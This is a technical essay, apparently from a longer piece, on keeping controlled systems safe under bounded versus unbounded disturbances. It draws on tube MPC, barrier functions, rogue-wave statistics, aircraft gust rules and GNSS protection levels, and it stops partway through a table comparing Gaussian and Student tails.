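Raković and Mayne, in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, call the increase in computational complexity marginal. The larger drawback is reduced performance. With W = 0.3, the cart's planner may use a motor command of at most 0.14 out of 0.5 and may not plan a position within 0.3 of a wall, even when nothing pushes the cart. Silva and Silvestre (2026), in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, object to tube control because it applies the worst-case margin at every step, whether or not the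 disturbance occurs. In an engine-control comparison in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026), the average combustion timing under tube control was above its target, and the engine responded more slowly to sudden changes than it did under a controller that used the estimated distribution of the disturbances.

### Robust barrier functions

A robust barrier function protects a system without planning its path. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the set to be held and negative outside. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the definition for continuous time: at every state in the set, some allowed control must keep h from falling too fast, for every disturbance within the bound, and the permitted rate of fall goes to zero at the edge. In discrete time a common form of the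 condition is

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − β)·h(x(t)) for every |w| ≤ W,

with β between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

Engineers often use such a condition as a safety filter, which changes the action from any other controller as little as the condition allows. Take the cart with h(x) = 1 − |x|, W = 0.2 and β = 0.5. Suppose that at x = 0.5 the main controller outputs a push of 0.5 to the right, which would aim the cart at 1.1. The condition permits an aiming point of at most 0.55, so the filter replaces the push of 0.5 with −0.05. Without the allowance for disturbances, the filter would have permitted a push of 0.15.

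Unlike a tube, the filter causes no loss of performance while the proposed actions satisfy the condition, but the loss grows near the edge. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that worst-case designs may need more conservative control inputs than designs with access to the true model. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adds that the loss is greatest when the real disturbances are much milder than the assumed worst case.

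### Finding the set and the controller together

In more than one dimension, finding a barrier function is hard, and finding a controller to go with it is harder, because the condition multiplies one unknown by the other. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, remove this obstacle for linear systems x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Dw(t). They restrict the search to an ellipsoid and a linear controller:

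b(x) = 1 − xᵀΩ⁻¹x, u(x) = YΩ⁻¹x.

The matrix Ω sets the shape of the ellipsoid b(x) ≥ 0, and Y sets the controller. Together they must satisfy b(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − β)·b(x(t)) for every disturbance of length at most 1. With two constants fixed in advance, this requirement becomes a matrix inequality that is linear in Ω and Y. Finding the largest-volume ellipsoid that contains all the starting states and lies inside the safe set is then a convex programme, an optimisation problem in which any local optimum is also global. If a solution exists, its controller keeps the system safe for ever with probability one.

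For the cart, which moves in one dimension, an ellipsoid is an interval. With W = 0.4, a cart that starts within 0.5 of the middle stays within 0.5 under the linear controller u = −x, because its next position, 0.2x + w, is at most 0.1 + 0.4 from the middle. In higher dimensions the largest invariant set is usually not an ellipsoid, so the method finds only part of it, but the computation is reliable.

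Fochesato and colleagues test the bounded case on a version of the double integrator, a two-dimensional system whose coordinates must both stay between −2 and 2. The main controller drives the state hard towards the upper right corner, and a safety filter built from the ellipsoid corrects it. In 50 simulated runs of 100 steps, the state never left the ellipsoid. The theorem already implies this, so the runs mainly check the implementation. They also test robustness only lightly, because the disturbance can move the state by at most 0.01 per step.

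For unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, a separate convex programme constrains the expected value of b and gives a failure probability only over a finite horizon.

They also consider what happens if the assumed bound is too small. If real disturbances reach a distance d beyond the assumed ball of radius 1, the ellipsoid scaled up by a factor of 1 + d is invariant under the same linear controller. The guarantee still holds if this larger ellipsoid fits inside the safe set and the motor can supply the larger commands.

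### When the bound holds only with high probability

Often an engineer can say only that a disturbance rarely exceeds W. Suppose that at each step it does so with probability at most q. If no disturbance exceeds W during T steps, a system that starts in the robust invariant set stays there. Failure therefore requires at least one excess, and the sum of the probabilities is again an upper bound, known as the union bound:

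P(failure within T steps) ≤ qT.

The disturbances need not be independent. If they are, the system survives with probability at least (1 − q)ᵀ, which is a slightly better bound. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) uses this version. It chooses bounded sets that each contain the Gaussian noise with probability p, and guarantees a landing in the target set with probability at least pᴺ over N steps. For 99 per cent over 100 steps, each set must contain the noise with probability about 99.99 per cent.

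Raising W now lowers the bound on the probability of failure but can restrict the controller to less of the track. Suppose the cart's disturbances are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.06, at ten steps a second. With W = 0.3, the controller can use the whole track, q is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound on failure within an hour is 2 per cent. With W = 0.4, it must keep to the inner half of the track, but q drops to 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ and the hourly bound to about one in a million. W cannot exceed 0.417, so the hourly bound cannot fall below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

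The bound counts every push larger than W as a failure, even though a cart near the middle easily stays safe after a push of 0.45. The true failure probability is therefore far lower if the controller steers the cart toward the middle. The bound is also uninformative over unlimited time, since qT exceeds 1 after two days when W = 0.3.

### Bounds estimated from data

The simplest way to estimate W is to take the largest disturbance on record and add a margin. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) takes the range between the smallest and largest observed errors and inflates it by a factor the user picks. No theorem supplies that factor, and a factor that is too small may underestimate W. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) warns that an underestimated bound fails to cover all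 the disturbances and undermines the controller's construction.

*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates a disturbance set from data and bounds the probability that a new disturbance falls outside it. The paper studies a vehicle that follows another at a set distance, where the disturbance includes the leader's unknown acceleration. The method starts from a generous worst-case set, fits a smaller set around the observed disturbances, and enlarges the smaller set whenever a new disturbance falls outside it. If the disturbances are independent and all have the same distribution, 10,000 samples are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that this probability is at most 0.0017.

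That is a weak basis for a long guarantee, because qT reaches 1 in fewer than 600 steps. The same formula requires about 31 million samples, or 36 days of recording, for a failure bound of 2 per cent over one hour at ten steps a second. All 300 simulated runs stayed within their limits, so the bound may be very pessimistic, but 300 runs are too few to establish a failure rate of one in a million.

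The same caution applies to conformal prediction, a method that sets a bound from the ranking of recent errors. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) contrasts an absolute guarantee when the bound is known in advance with a guarantee of probability 1 − α when the bound is estimated. Conformal coverage normally applies to one new value at a time. Over T steps, the union bound limits the probability that at least one disturbance exceeds its bound to αT, which for α = 0.05 reaches 1 at 20 steps and no longer guarantees anything.

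Assuming a bound so large that nobody doubts it would avoid these problems, but it may leave no invariant set. If the largest recorded push on the cart is 0.28, a margin of 25 per cent gives W = 0.35 and an inner interval of half-width 0.75. A margin of 50 per cent gives W = 0.42, and the controller can no longer keep the cart within any interval. Gao and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. With the large worst-case set, the conventional tube controller found no valid plan from either of two test states. They had chosen states from which it would fail, so the test illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

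Sometimes physics gives a bound that is both credible and small. In Silva and Silvestre's work, the disturbance is the error of a simplified orbital model as one spacecraft approaches another from up to two kilometres away. Most of this error comes from the Earth's flattened shape. They compared the model with a detailed simulator on a grid of states, took the largest errors and added 25 per cent, which gave a bound per step of about 2 metres along the orbit and 3 metres vertically. At five times this bound, the controller still had a robust invariant set, but the set covered 33.6 per cent of the region where the controller applies one fixed linear rule, down from 67 per cent without disturbances. A grid can miss larger errors between its points, but the fivefold margin makes this much less of a concern.

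Without such a reserve, the designer can strengthen the machine. A motor limit of 0.6 would let the cart hold a half-width of 0.9 against pushes of 0.42. The designer can also monitor for signs that the bound is wrong. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, flew a small quadrotor near the ground and switched on a fan that its model did not include. This kind of disturbance can cause a crash even under a robust safety policy. Their system compared the observed motion with the assumed bounds, detected the mismatch and moved the quadrotor away from the region where its model had become unreliable. Such a monitor works only if there is some warning, and a single gust far above the bound may come without any.

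## Wind gusts and ocean waves: whether real disturbances have a maximum

The cart could stay on its track for ever under bounded pushes but was certain to fail under steady Gaussian ones. Which result applies can depend on details that nobody would measure. For example, each disturbance on the flat track, with walls at ±1, could be the sum of 25 independent pushes of 0.04, each equally likely to go left or right. The sum has a standard deviation of 0.2 and roughly the shape of a Gaussian curve, but it cannot exceed 1 in either direction, so a cart that always aims for the middle never passes a wall.

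With 26 pushes of 0.0392, the standard deviation is still 0.2. But 26 pushes in the same direction move the cart by 1.02, which happens about once in 34 million steps. At ten steps a second, this cart lasts 39 days on average and eventually fails with probability one. The Gaussian model predicts a mean time to failure of 48 hours for both carts, which is wrong for both, though the model is inaccurate only in the far tail.

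### A ceiling too high to help

Real gusts and waves cannot be arbitrarily large, because the atmosphere holds a finite amount of energy and a storm blows over a finite stretch of sea for a finite time. Waves also break when their height passes about a seventh of the wavelength in deep water, or roughly 0.78 of the depth in shallow water. The Draupner gas platform in the North Sea stands in 70 metres of water, according to *Real world ocean rogue waves explained without the modulational instability*, so by the shallow-water limit no wave there can be higher than about 55 metres. The standard statistical model of the sea, however, in theory allows a wave of any height, as *Rogue waters* (2011) notes.

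A maximum therefore exists, but knowing this helps a designer very little. Suppose a platform can survive waves up to 30 metres, while waves up to 55 metres are possible. If the probability of meeting a wave above 30 metres in the coming year is always at least some fixed positive number, eventual failure is certain by the same geometric bound that applied to the cart, just as it would be if wave height had no maximum. The platform's survival over any realistic period depends on how often waves exceed 30 metres, and the 55-metre maximum has almost no effect on that frequency.

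### The gust that an airliner must withstand

Aircraft regulators specify a gust to design for, without claiming that it is the strongest possible. The current US rule, in eCFR's *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads*, sets a reference gust speed of 56 feet per second (17.07 metres per second) at sea level, falling to 44 feet per second at 15,000 feet and about 21 at 60,000 feet. These are equivalent airspeeds, which correct for the thinner air at altitude. The European rule, CS 25.341, has the same values and appears with several neighbouring rules on the European aviation regulator's page *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions* (EASA, 2016).

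Both rules also fix the shape of the gust. After the aircraft has flown a distance s into it, the gust speed is

U(s) = (U_ds/2) · (1 − cos(πs/H)) for s between 0 and 2H,

and zero afterwards. The speed rises smoothly to its peak U_ds at distance H and falls back to zero at 2H. FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), guidance from the US regulator, gives the peak as

U_ds = U_ref · F_g · (H/350)^(1/6),

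with H in feet. U_ref is the reference speed. F_g is a factor of at most 1 that allows for the time the aircraft spends at other altitudes. With F_g = 1 at sea level, a gust that takes 350 feet to build up peaks at 17.07 metres per second, and one that takes 30 feet peaks at about 11.3. A flexible wing may respond most strongly to a gust of intermediate length, so engineers calculate the response for a series of lengths, usually 10 to 20, and keep the worst result for each part of the structure.

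The limit load is the load in steady level flight plus or minus the largest extra load from these gusts. The structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. The ultimate load is the limit load times a safety factor of 1.5, and the structure must carry it without breaking. If the design gust doubles the steady load on a wing, the limit load is 2 times the steady load and the ultimate load is 3 times. If the extra load grows in proportion to gust speed, a gust would have to be twice as strong as the design gust to reach the ultimate load. But the safety factor also has to cover weak materials and calculation errors, so not all of this margin is available for gusts.

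The gust speeds come from flight records. FAA's *Revised Discrete Gust Load Design Requirements* (1994) traces them to 1933, when NACA, NASA's forerunner, began to measure gusts in flight. From 1946, recorders on many types of airliner measured speed, load factor and height. A British programme that used digital flight recorders later supplied the data for the present gust speeds and lengths. Engineers infer each gust from the jolt that the recorder registers.

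According to the FAA's guidance, the reference speeds represent gusts that an aircraft always flying at the given altitude would meet once in 70,000 hours. If such gusts arrive independently, that aircraft has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one in 70,000 hours. A fleet flying 70 million hours in the same conditions should meet about a thousand. The design gust is therefore rare but expected, and the margin above it has to cover stronger gusts.

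A second requirement in the rules treats turbulence as a continuous random process with Gaussian gust speeds. For aircraft with a strongly non-linear response, engineers must assume a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the limit intensity, so the limit intensity equals 2.5 standard deviations. Gaussian turbulence of that severity would exceed this level, in one direction or the other, about 1.2 per cent of the time. Here too, the regulator picks a level to design for, because a Gaussian distribution has no maximum.

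When the FAA adopted the statistical requirement in 1980, it also kept the single design gust because individual gusts might lie outside the normal statistics of turbulence. A later review found no single method that handled both individual gusts and turbulence satisfactorily. Research flights support the FAA's caution about applying Gaussian statistics to extreme gusts. For engines under the wings, engineers have to combine a vertical and a sideways gust. Measurements of severe gusts led regulators to scale such pairs by a further factor of 0.85 beyond what a Gaussian process would imply, which in this case made the requirement milder.

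### From a Gaussian sea to the Draupner wave

The Gaussian model of the sea starts from a simple picture. The surface is the sum of many small waves whose phases, the positions of their crests relative to each other, are random. *Prediction of freak waves from buoy measurements* describes this as a popular theory and notes that current operational models of the ocean give no information about the phases. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such independent contributions is close to Gaussian. If the waves also have similar periods, the height H from trough to crest follows a Rayleigh distribution:

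P(H > h) = exp(−2(h/H_s)²).

H_s is the significant wave height, four times the standard deviation of the surface elevation. A common definition of a rogue wave is one higher than 2H_s. The formula gives this a probability of exp(−8), or about one wave in 3,000. With a wave every ten seconds, an observer at a fixed point would see a rogue wave every eight or nine hours on average.

The crest height c, measured from the mean water level, also has a Rayleigh distribution. In the Gaussian model, crests and troughs are mirror images, so a wave's crest height is half its total height and P(c > a) = exp(−8(a/H_s)²).

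On 1 January 1995, a downward-looking laser on the Draupner platform measured a wave 25.6 metres high, according to *Rogue waves and large deviations for 2D pure gravity deep water waves* (2025). *Large waves and navigation hazards of the Eastern Mediterranean Sea* reports that the wave was 2.15 times the significant wave height of 11.9 metres, and that its crest was 1.55 times the significant wave height, or about 18.4 metres. Scientific American's *Dangerous Rogue Waves Aren’t Random* calls the wave the first hard evidence of rogue waves and reports that it threw heavy equipment across the deck and bent steel supports.

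The height of this wave is reasonably consistent with the Gaussian model, which predicts a wave that high about once in 10,000 waves, or once in 29 hours of such a sea at ten seconds a wave. The crest is much harder to reconcile with the model, which predicts one that high only about once in 220 million waves, or once in 70 years of uninterrupted storm.

Much of the discrepancy arises because real waves have sharper crests and flatter troughs than the symmetrical Gaussian surface, an effect that second-order wave models include. *The sinking of the El Faro* (2017) studies the sea in which a cargo ship sank during a hurricane. Using simulations, it estimates that a crest exceeds 1.25H_s about once in 10,000 waves, both in that storm and in the Draupner storm. The Gaussian formula gives once in 270,000, and this factor of 27 is a serious error when choosing the height of a deck.

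### How well the models fit large records

For wave heights, by contrast, the Gaussian model tends to overpredict extremes. *FOWD* (2020), a large public dataset of buoy measurements, contains about a fifth as many rogue waves as the linear theory predicts. Buoys may underestimate extreme waves, and breaking may prevent some rogue waves from forming. The theory also has a weakness, because it assumes that each crest is as high as the neighbouring trough is deep.

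An empirical formula by Forristall does better. With σ as the standard deviation of the surface, it is

P(H > h) = exp(−(h/σ)^2.126 / 8.42).

The slightly larger exponent makes the tail thinner, so the formula predicts that about one wave in 19,500 is a rogue wave, six or seven times fewer than the Rayleigh formula predicts. *Random walks across the sea* (2015) reports excellent agreement with 30 years of wave data. Forristall's distribution has no maximum either.

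Averages over many seas can hide large differences between them. *Stochastic analysis of ocean wave states with and without rogue waves* (2014) compares two recordings. One, from the North Sea, follows the Rayleigh distribution closely. The other contains rogue waves, and the tail of its distribution falls only exponentially, so the Rayleigh formula underestimates the largest waves by very large factors. That recording covers just 30 hours, which is too short to show how often the formula fails.

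Even the third-order wave models may underestimate how often the highest crests occur. In *The Making of the Andrea Wave and other Rogues*, Donelan and Magnusson examine a day of measurements from the Ekofisk platform in the North Sea, 9 November 2007, which included a crest of 1.63H_s. A third-order model matches the crests between 0.8 and 1.08H_s, but higher crests occurred more often than the model predicts. Only two crests that day reached 1.25H_s, so the disagreement depends on a few waves.

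A recent North Sea dataset is much larger. Georgia Tech describes about 27,500 laser records of 30 minutes each, spread over 18 years. Together they cover about 570 days. According to Scientific American, the analysis attributes rogue waves to several wave trains meeting. That is close to the Gaussian model's starting point, a sum of many waves.

Some studies suggest a maximum wave height within a given storm. Donelan and Magnusson calculate that the Andrea wave could have been higher, but breaking would have limited its crest to 1.7 times the significant wave height, H_s. Marine Link reports this as the greatest height that rogue waves can reach for a given H_s. If so, the Andrea crest was within about 4 per cent of the limit. The limit rises with H_s, so it gives an overall maximum only if the severity of the storm is also bounded.

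One recorded wave appears to break the limit. *Measuring a rogue?* (2022) investigates a buoy record of a 21.25-metre wave, or 3.06H_s, in a half-hour when the Rayleigh formula gives a most probable maximum of 1.64H_s. The crest was 12.66 metres, which works out at 1.82H_s, so either the buoy's reading was wrong or 1.7H_s is not a strict limit.

Data cleaning can also create a maximum. *Rogue ocean waves and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2021) analyses 615,978 rogue waves from buoys, after a standard quality filter that keeps only crests below 1.5H_s. This filter would have removed the Draupner and Andrea waves. It may be sensible for buoys, which produce spurious spikes, but anyone who used the filtered data to look for the highest possible crest might find only the filter's limit.

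Even if the waves were Gaussian, the ship motion a controller has to limit might not be. *Assessing the Ship Motion Prediction Capabilities of the Open-Source Model NEMOH* (2025) compares measured ship motions with the Rayleigh distribution. It finds no significant departure in the crests and troughs of pitch, the fore-and-aft rocking, but the extremes of roll do depart from it in the upper tail.

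### Return periods in place of a maximum

Offshore engineers avoid the question of whether wave height has a maximum by designing for a return period. Each year, there is a 1/100 probability that the largest wave will be higher than the 100-year wave. The Norwegian standard NORSOK N-003, for example, uses a yearly probability of 1/100 for the ordinary strength check and 1/10,000 for a second check, in which the structure may be damaged but must not collapse.

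If the years are independent, a platform in service for 30 years has a 26 per cent chance of meeting a wave above the 100-year level and a 0.3 per cent chance of meeting one above the 10,000-year level. Engineers have to extrapolate the 10,000-year level from a few decades of measurements.

### What the data can say about an endpoint

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this extrapolation. It describes the tail of a distribution above a high threshold v. For a very wide class of distributions, the amount by which an observation exceeds v approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

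P(X > v + y | X > v) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β measures the typical size of an excess. The shape parameter ξ determines what kind of tail it is:

- If ξ is below zero, the tail stops at a finite endpoint, v + β/|ξ|.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β), a light tail. Gaussian and Rayleigh distributions belong here, as do a few unusual distributions with an endpoint.
- If ξ is above zero, the tail falls as a power of y. Satellite navigation errors raise this possibility, with large consequences for safety margins.

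Engineers have long applied extreme value distributions to gusts as well as waves, as in Peckham's *A Summary of Atmospheric Turbulence Recorded by NATO Aircraft*.

Suppose a platform has recorded waves for 20 years. In 100 separate storms the highest wave exceeded 15 metres, and the best fit to the excesses is ξ = −0.1 and β = 2 metres. The estimated maximum is then 15 + 2/0.1 = 35 metres. For a maximum-likelihood fit to k storms, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, here 0.09. The 95 per cent confidence interval for ξ therefore runs from −0.28 to 0.08, which includes all three kinds of tail. The table shows the results for different values of ξ in that interval, with β refitted to the same data each time.

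| ξ | β (metres) | 100-year wave | 10,000-year wave | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | 2.39 | 22 m | 23 m | 24 m |
| −0.10 | 2.00 | 24 m | 28 m | 35 m |
| 0 | 1.78 | 26 m | 34 m | none |
| 0.08 | 1.61 | 28 m | 42 m | none |

The 100-year wave is fairly well determined, the 10,000-year wave much less so, and the maximum hardly at all. The platform that can survive waves of up to 30 metres passes the 10,000-year check in the first two rows and fails it in the last two. It would be safe from waves for ever only in the first row.

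More data reduces the uncertainty slowly. If the estimate stayed at −0.1, excluding zero would take about 310 storms, or 62 years of records. At −0.05, it would take nearly 280 years, and the climate would have to stay the same throughout. A lower threshold provides more storms, but the formula describes only the far tail, so including moderate storms can bias the estimate.

Some endpoints are practically impossible to detect from data. Cutting off the cart's Gaussian noise at five standard deviations, as in the earlier example, changes its true ξ from 0 to −1, because the probability density is still positive right up to the cut. But a sample of a few thousand looks the same with or without the cut. Even a confidence interval for ξ entirely below zero would not be enough for lasting safety, because the endpoint would also have to be below what the structure can survive.

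### The case for each model

The central limit theorem is the best reason to use Gaussian noise, because many disturbances really are sums of small, nearly independent effects. Gaussian noise is also very convenient, because a linear system that starts from a known or Gaussian state stays Gaussian, and an engineer only has to track its mean and covariance. But the theorem describes the middle of the distribution much better than the far tail, where failures happen, so Gaussian noise is not always the cautious choice. With the 25 pushes, the Gaussian formula gave a positive probability to an impossible event. For the Draupner crest, it gave a very small probability to an event that second-order effects make far more likely.

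Physics supports the bounded model, and a known bound makes a worst-case guarantee possible. However, *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* argues that known bounds are uncommon in practice and that assuming them makes controllers too conservative. It also states that a system with unbounded noise leaves its safe set with probability one. This is true for noise that keeps its strength, but not always for noise that fades near a rest point.

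Over a short horizon, two models that agree on how often a disturbance exceeds what the machine can withstand will give similar failure probabilities, even if only one of them has a maximum above that level. Over unlimited time, whether the system can be kept safe with probability one depends on the maximum, which measurements will seldom locate. Physics gave a small enough bound for the approaching spacecraft, but it gives none for a platform in a storm.

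A designer can still treat the 10,000-year wave as a bound that holds with high probability, which limits the probability that waves cause a failure within 30 years to 0.3 per cent. This limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the wave's height, which in the example could be anywhere from 23 to 42 metres.

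## Satellite navigation errors: what heavy tails do to safety margins

An aircraft landing by satellite navigation relies on an error bound that holds only with a stated high probability. Its receiver recalculates the bound throughout the approach because the satellites in view and the quality of their signals keep changing.

### Protection levels and alert limits

A receiver works out its position from its distances, or ranges, to several satellites. Every range has an error because the satellite's clock and published orbit are slightly wrong, the atmosphere delays the signal, and part of the signal arrives late after bouncing off buildings or the ground (multipath).

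Nobody on board can observe the resulting position error. The receiver therefore computes a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a tiny stated probability. It compares this distance with the alert limit, which the Uganda Civil Aviation Authority defines as the error tolerance that a system should not exceed without issuing an alert. The approach can go ahead if the protection level is below the alert limit, but not if the level is above it, even when the true error is only one metre. The danger is that the error exceeds the alert limit and the system issues no alert.

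EGNOS is a European network of ground stations and relay satellites that corrects and monitors GPS. The most demanding approach it supports, LPV-200, guides an aircraft down to 200 feet (61 metres), where the pilot must see the runway or climb away. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists the integrity requirement as 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, with an alert within six seconds, so at most one approach in five million may involve an intolerable error without a timely alert. The vertical accuracy figure is 4 metres for 95 per cent of the time. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a vertical alert limit of 35 metres.

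*Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, by Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, explains that the six seconds start when the position error passes the protection level. EGNOS may use 5.2 of them, which leaves 0.8 for the cockpit display. An amendment to the international standard behind these requirements was due to apply from 26 November 2026, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026). It is meant to change the definitions of area navigation and related terms, not the integrity figures.

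### From range errors to a position bound

The vertical position error is a weighted sum of the n range errors:

e = s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + … + sₙεₙ.

The weights sᵢ depend on where the satellites are in the sky. If the range errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviations σᵢ, then e is also Gaussian, and its variance σ² is the sum of sᵢ²σᵢ². The protection level is Kσ, where K is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian exceeds with the permitted probability. K is 5 for a probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.33 for 10⁻⁷. With σ = 3 metres and K = 5.33, the protection level is 16 metres, well below the 35-metre limit.

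Real range errors are not exactly Gaussian. In 2000, Bruce DeCleene proposed a way to keep the simple formula anyway, which engineers call overbounding. Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, describe the idea, which takes three steps in practice:

1. Engineers collect range errors under similar conditions, such as satellites at the same angle above the horizon, and find the share F(x) of errors that are at most x.
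2. They widen a Gaussian centred on zero until it gives at least as much probability as the data to errors beyond every distance, on both sides. If G(x) is the Gaussian's probability of an error of at most x, this means G(x) ≥ F(x) for negative x and G(x) ≤ F(x) for positive x.
3. The receiver puts the widened standard deviations into the formula for σ, as if the errors really were Gaussian.

DeCleene proved that the third step validly turns a bound on the range errors into a bound on the position error. The proof requires the range errors to be independent, and both their real distributions and the bounding distributions to be symmetric about zero with a single peak.

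The single peak matters even in simple cases. Suppose a range error is zero half the time and otherwise half a metre, equally often in each direction. An error spread evenly between −1 and 1 metre bounds it, because the bounding error is at least as likely to be any given distance or more from zero. But the bound fails when two independent errors are added. The sum of two real errors is at least half a metre from zero with probability 0.625, compared with 0.5625 for the sum of two bounding errors.

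Maliet and colleagues drop the requirements of symmetry and a single peak, but need a larger protection level. For K = 5, they multiply it by 1.14 with ten independent sources of error and by 1.45 with forty. An older method, paired overbounding, uses one Gaussian shifted left and another shifted right. It requires only that the errors be independent, but the shifts can be large.

The assumption that these errors are independent is doubtful. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* states that it is virtually never true, because nearby signal paths share atmospheric delays and reflections come from the same surroundings. If two equal errors that add in the same direction have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their sum is 22 per cent larger than the formula for independent errors gives. A bound intended to be at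 five standard deviations is then at only 4.1, and the error exceeds it nearly 80 times as often.

### Why a Gaussian bound can be both wasteful and unsafe

Clock, orbit and multipath errors often have heavy tails. Navigation engineers use the term loosely, for any distribution with more large errors than a Gaussian fitted to its middle. The bounding Gaussian must be very wide to cover the large errors, so it overstates the size of ordinary ones. This excess carries through the weighted sum and increases the protection level.

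Yan and colleagues measured the effect with three years of orbit and clock data from GPS and from Galileo, the European satellite system. Most satellites had clearly heavy-tailed errors. They drew errors from the measured distributions to simulate receivers at 288 places around the world, every ten minutes for a day. With GPS alone and Gaussian bounds, the 99.5th percentile of the day's protection levels was more than 50 metres at most places. Adding Galileo raised this figure above 60 metres, even though a receiver can average out more error with more satellites, because Galileo's heavier tails required very wide Gaussians. The 35-metre approach was unavailable in 46 per cent of cases.

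Earlier studies had found worldwide coverage from the same two systems. Yan and colleagues attribute the different result to different assumptions about the errors. One of the earlier studies set the standard deviation of the bound on Galileo's errors at 0.96 metres, significantly less than the measured data required.

If the true error distribution has a heavier tail than a Gaussian, any Gaussian bound, however wide, falls below that tail beyond some error size. Maliet and colleagues explain that engineers therefore require the bound to hold only up to an error somewhat larger than the one that matters for the stated risk. But the data seldom include errors that large, and Inside GNSS calls it very optimistic to assume that the unobserved part of the tail stays below a Gaussian.

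### Non-Gaussian bounds

Yan and colleagues also tested an earlier alternative, the Principal Gaussian overbound. It starts from a mixture of two Gaussians, a narrow one for ordinary errors and a wide one for large errors, and adjusts both until the mixture covers the data. With a new fault detector, the overbound brought the 99.5 per cent figure for combined GPS and Galileo below 40 metres at most places, and the 35-metre approach was available in over 92 per cent of cases. The gain came from the bound, since the new detector performed the same as the standard method when it used Gaussian bounds.

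Even so, aviation would need higher availability. The approach was available 99.5 per cent of the time over only 4 per cent of the Earth. The Principal Gaussian method also assumes that errors average zero, but real errors usually do not.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, combine a Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution, whose density is

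f(x) = 1 / (πλ(1 + (x/λ)²)).

The Cauchy distribution has a sharp peak and an extremely heavy tail, and Li and colleagues use it for its peak. Their first example is a mixture in which 90 per cent of errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre and 10 per cent have one of 10 metres. About 62 per cent of these errors are within a metre of zero. The Gaussian bound needs a standard deviation of 8.72 metres and puts only 9 per cent of its probability in that range, while the Cauchy bound, with λ = 0.83 metres, puts 56 per cent there. The Cauchy bound would be useless in the tail, because the error it predicts will be exceeded one time in a billion is about 530,000 kilometres.

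The method therefore uses the Cauchy bound for small errors and the Gaussian bound for large ones. Li and colleagues join the two with a stretch of constant density, from 12.8 to 22.6 metres in the example, because switching directly from one to the other would make the density jump upwards, which would create extra peaks and invalidate DeCleene's proof. For errors that are lopsided or have a non-zero mean, they build a pair of bounds, one for each side.

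In a simulation of 24 hours of satellite positions with the symmetric mixture, the new bound gave a vertical protection level 15 per cent lower on average than a Gaussian bound did. For lopsided errors, the researchers used one hour of measurements from Hong Kong. They kept only the 4,562 errors from satellites 30 to 35 degrees above the horizon, where multipath is troublesome. The new bound's protection level was 21 per cent lower than that of NavDEN, an earlier non-Gaussian bound, and 47 per cent lower than that of a refined Gaussian method. The largest vertical error in the hour was 2.89 metres, and every protection level exceeded the error at the time.

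These reductions are useful, but the safety of the new bound still depends on a Gaussian tail. The target probability was 10⁻⁹. If the 4,562 errors were independent and none had exceeded some level, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of exceeding that level is below about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Direct evidence for the 10⁻⁹ target would require three billion independent errors, or 95 years of recording at one per second.

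The simulated mixture shows that a fitted tail can be wrong even when the true distribution is known. A tenth of its errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres, so a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8.72 metres underestimates the probability of very large errors. By direct calculation, the Gaussian falls below the true tail at about 37 metres, a distance that errors exceed with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the Gaussian gives a limit of 53 metres for a single range error, while the true limit is 57 metres. The gap is small because the mixture's tail is also Gaussian. It could be much larger if the tail fell as a power of the distance.

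### Five standard deviations under two distributions

The cart between two walls had a margin of five standard deviations on each side. Under Gaussian disturbances, the failure probability per step was 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Now let the disturbances follow a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. This distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, so aiming for the middle is still the best policy. But the probability of a disturbance larger than x falls only as 1/x³ when x is large. For a margin of k standard deviations, the exact failure probability per step is

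p = 1 − (2/π)(arctan k + k/(1 + k²)),

which is close to 0.42/k³ for large k. At k = 5 it is 3.2 × 10⁻³, over 5,000 times the Gaussian value. At ten steps a second, the mean time to failure drops from 48 hours to 31 seconds.

| Margin in standard deviations | Gaussian: failure probability per step | Gaussian: mean time to failure | Student: failure probability per step | Student: mean time to failure |
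|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.046 | 2.2 seconds | 0.041 | 2.5 seconds |
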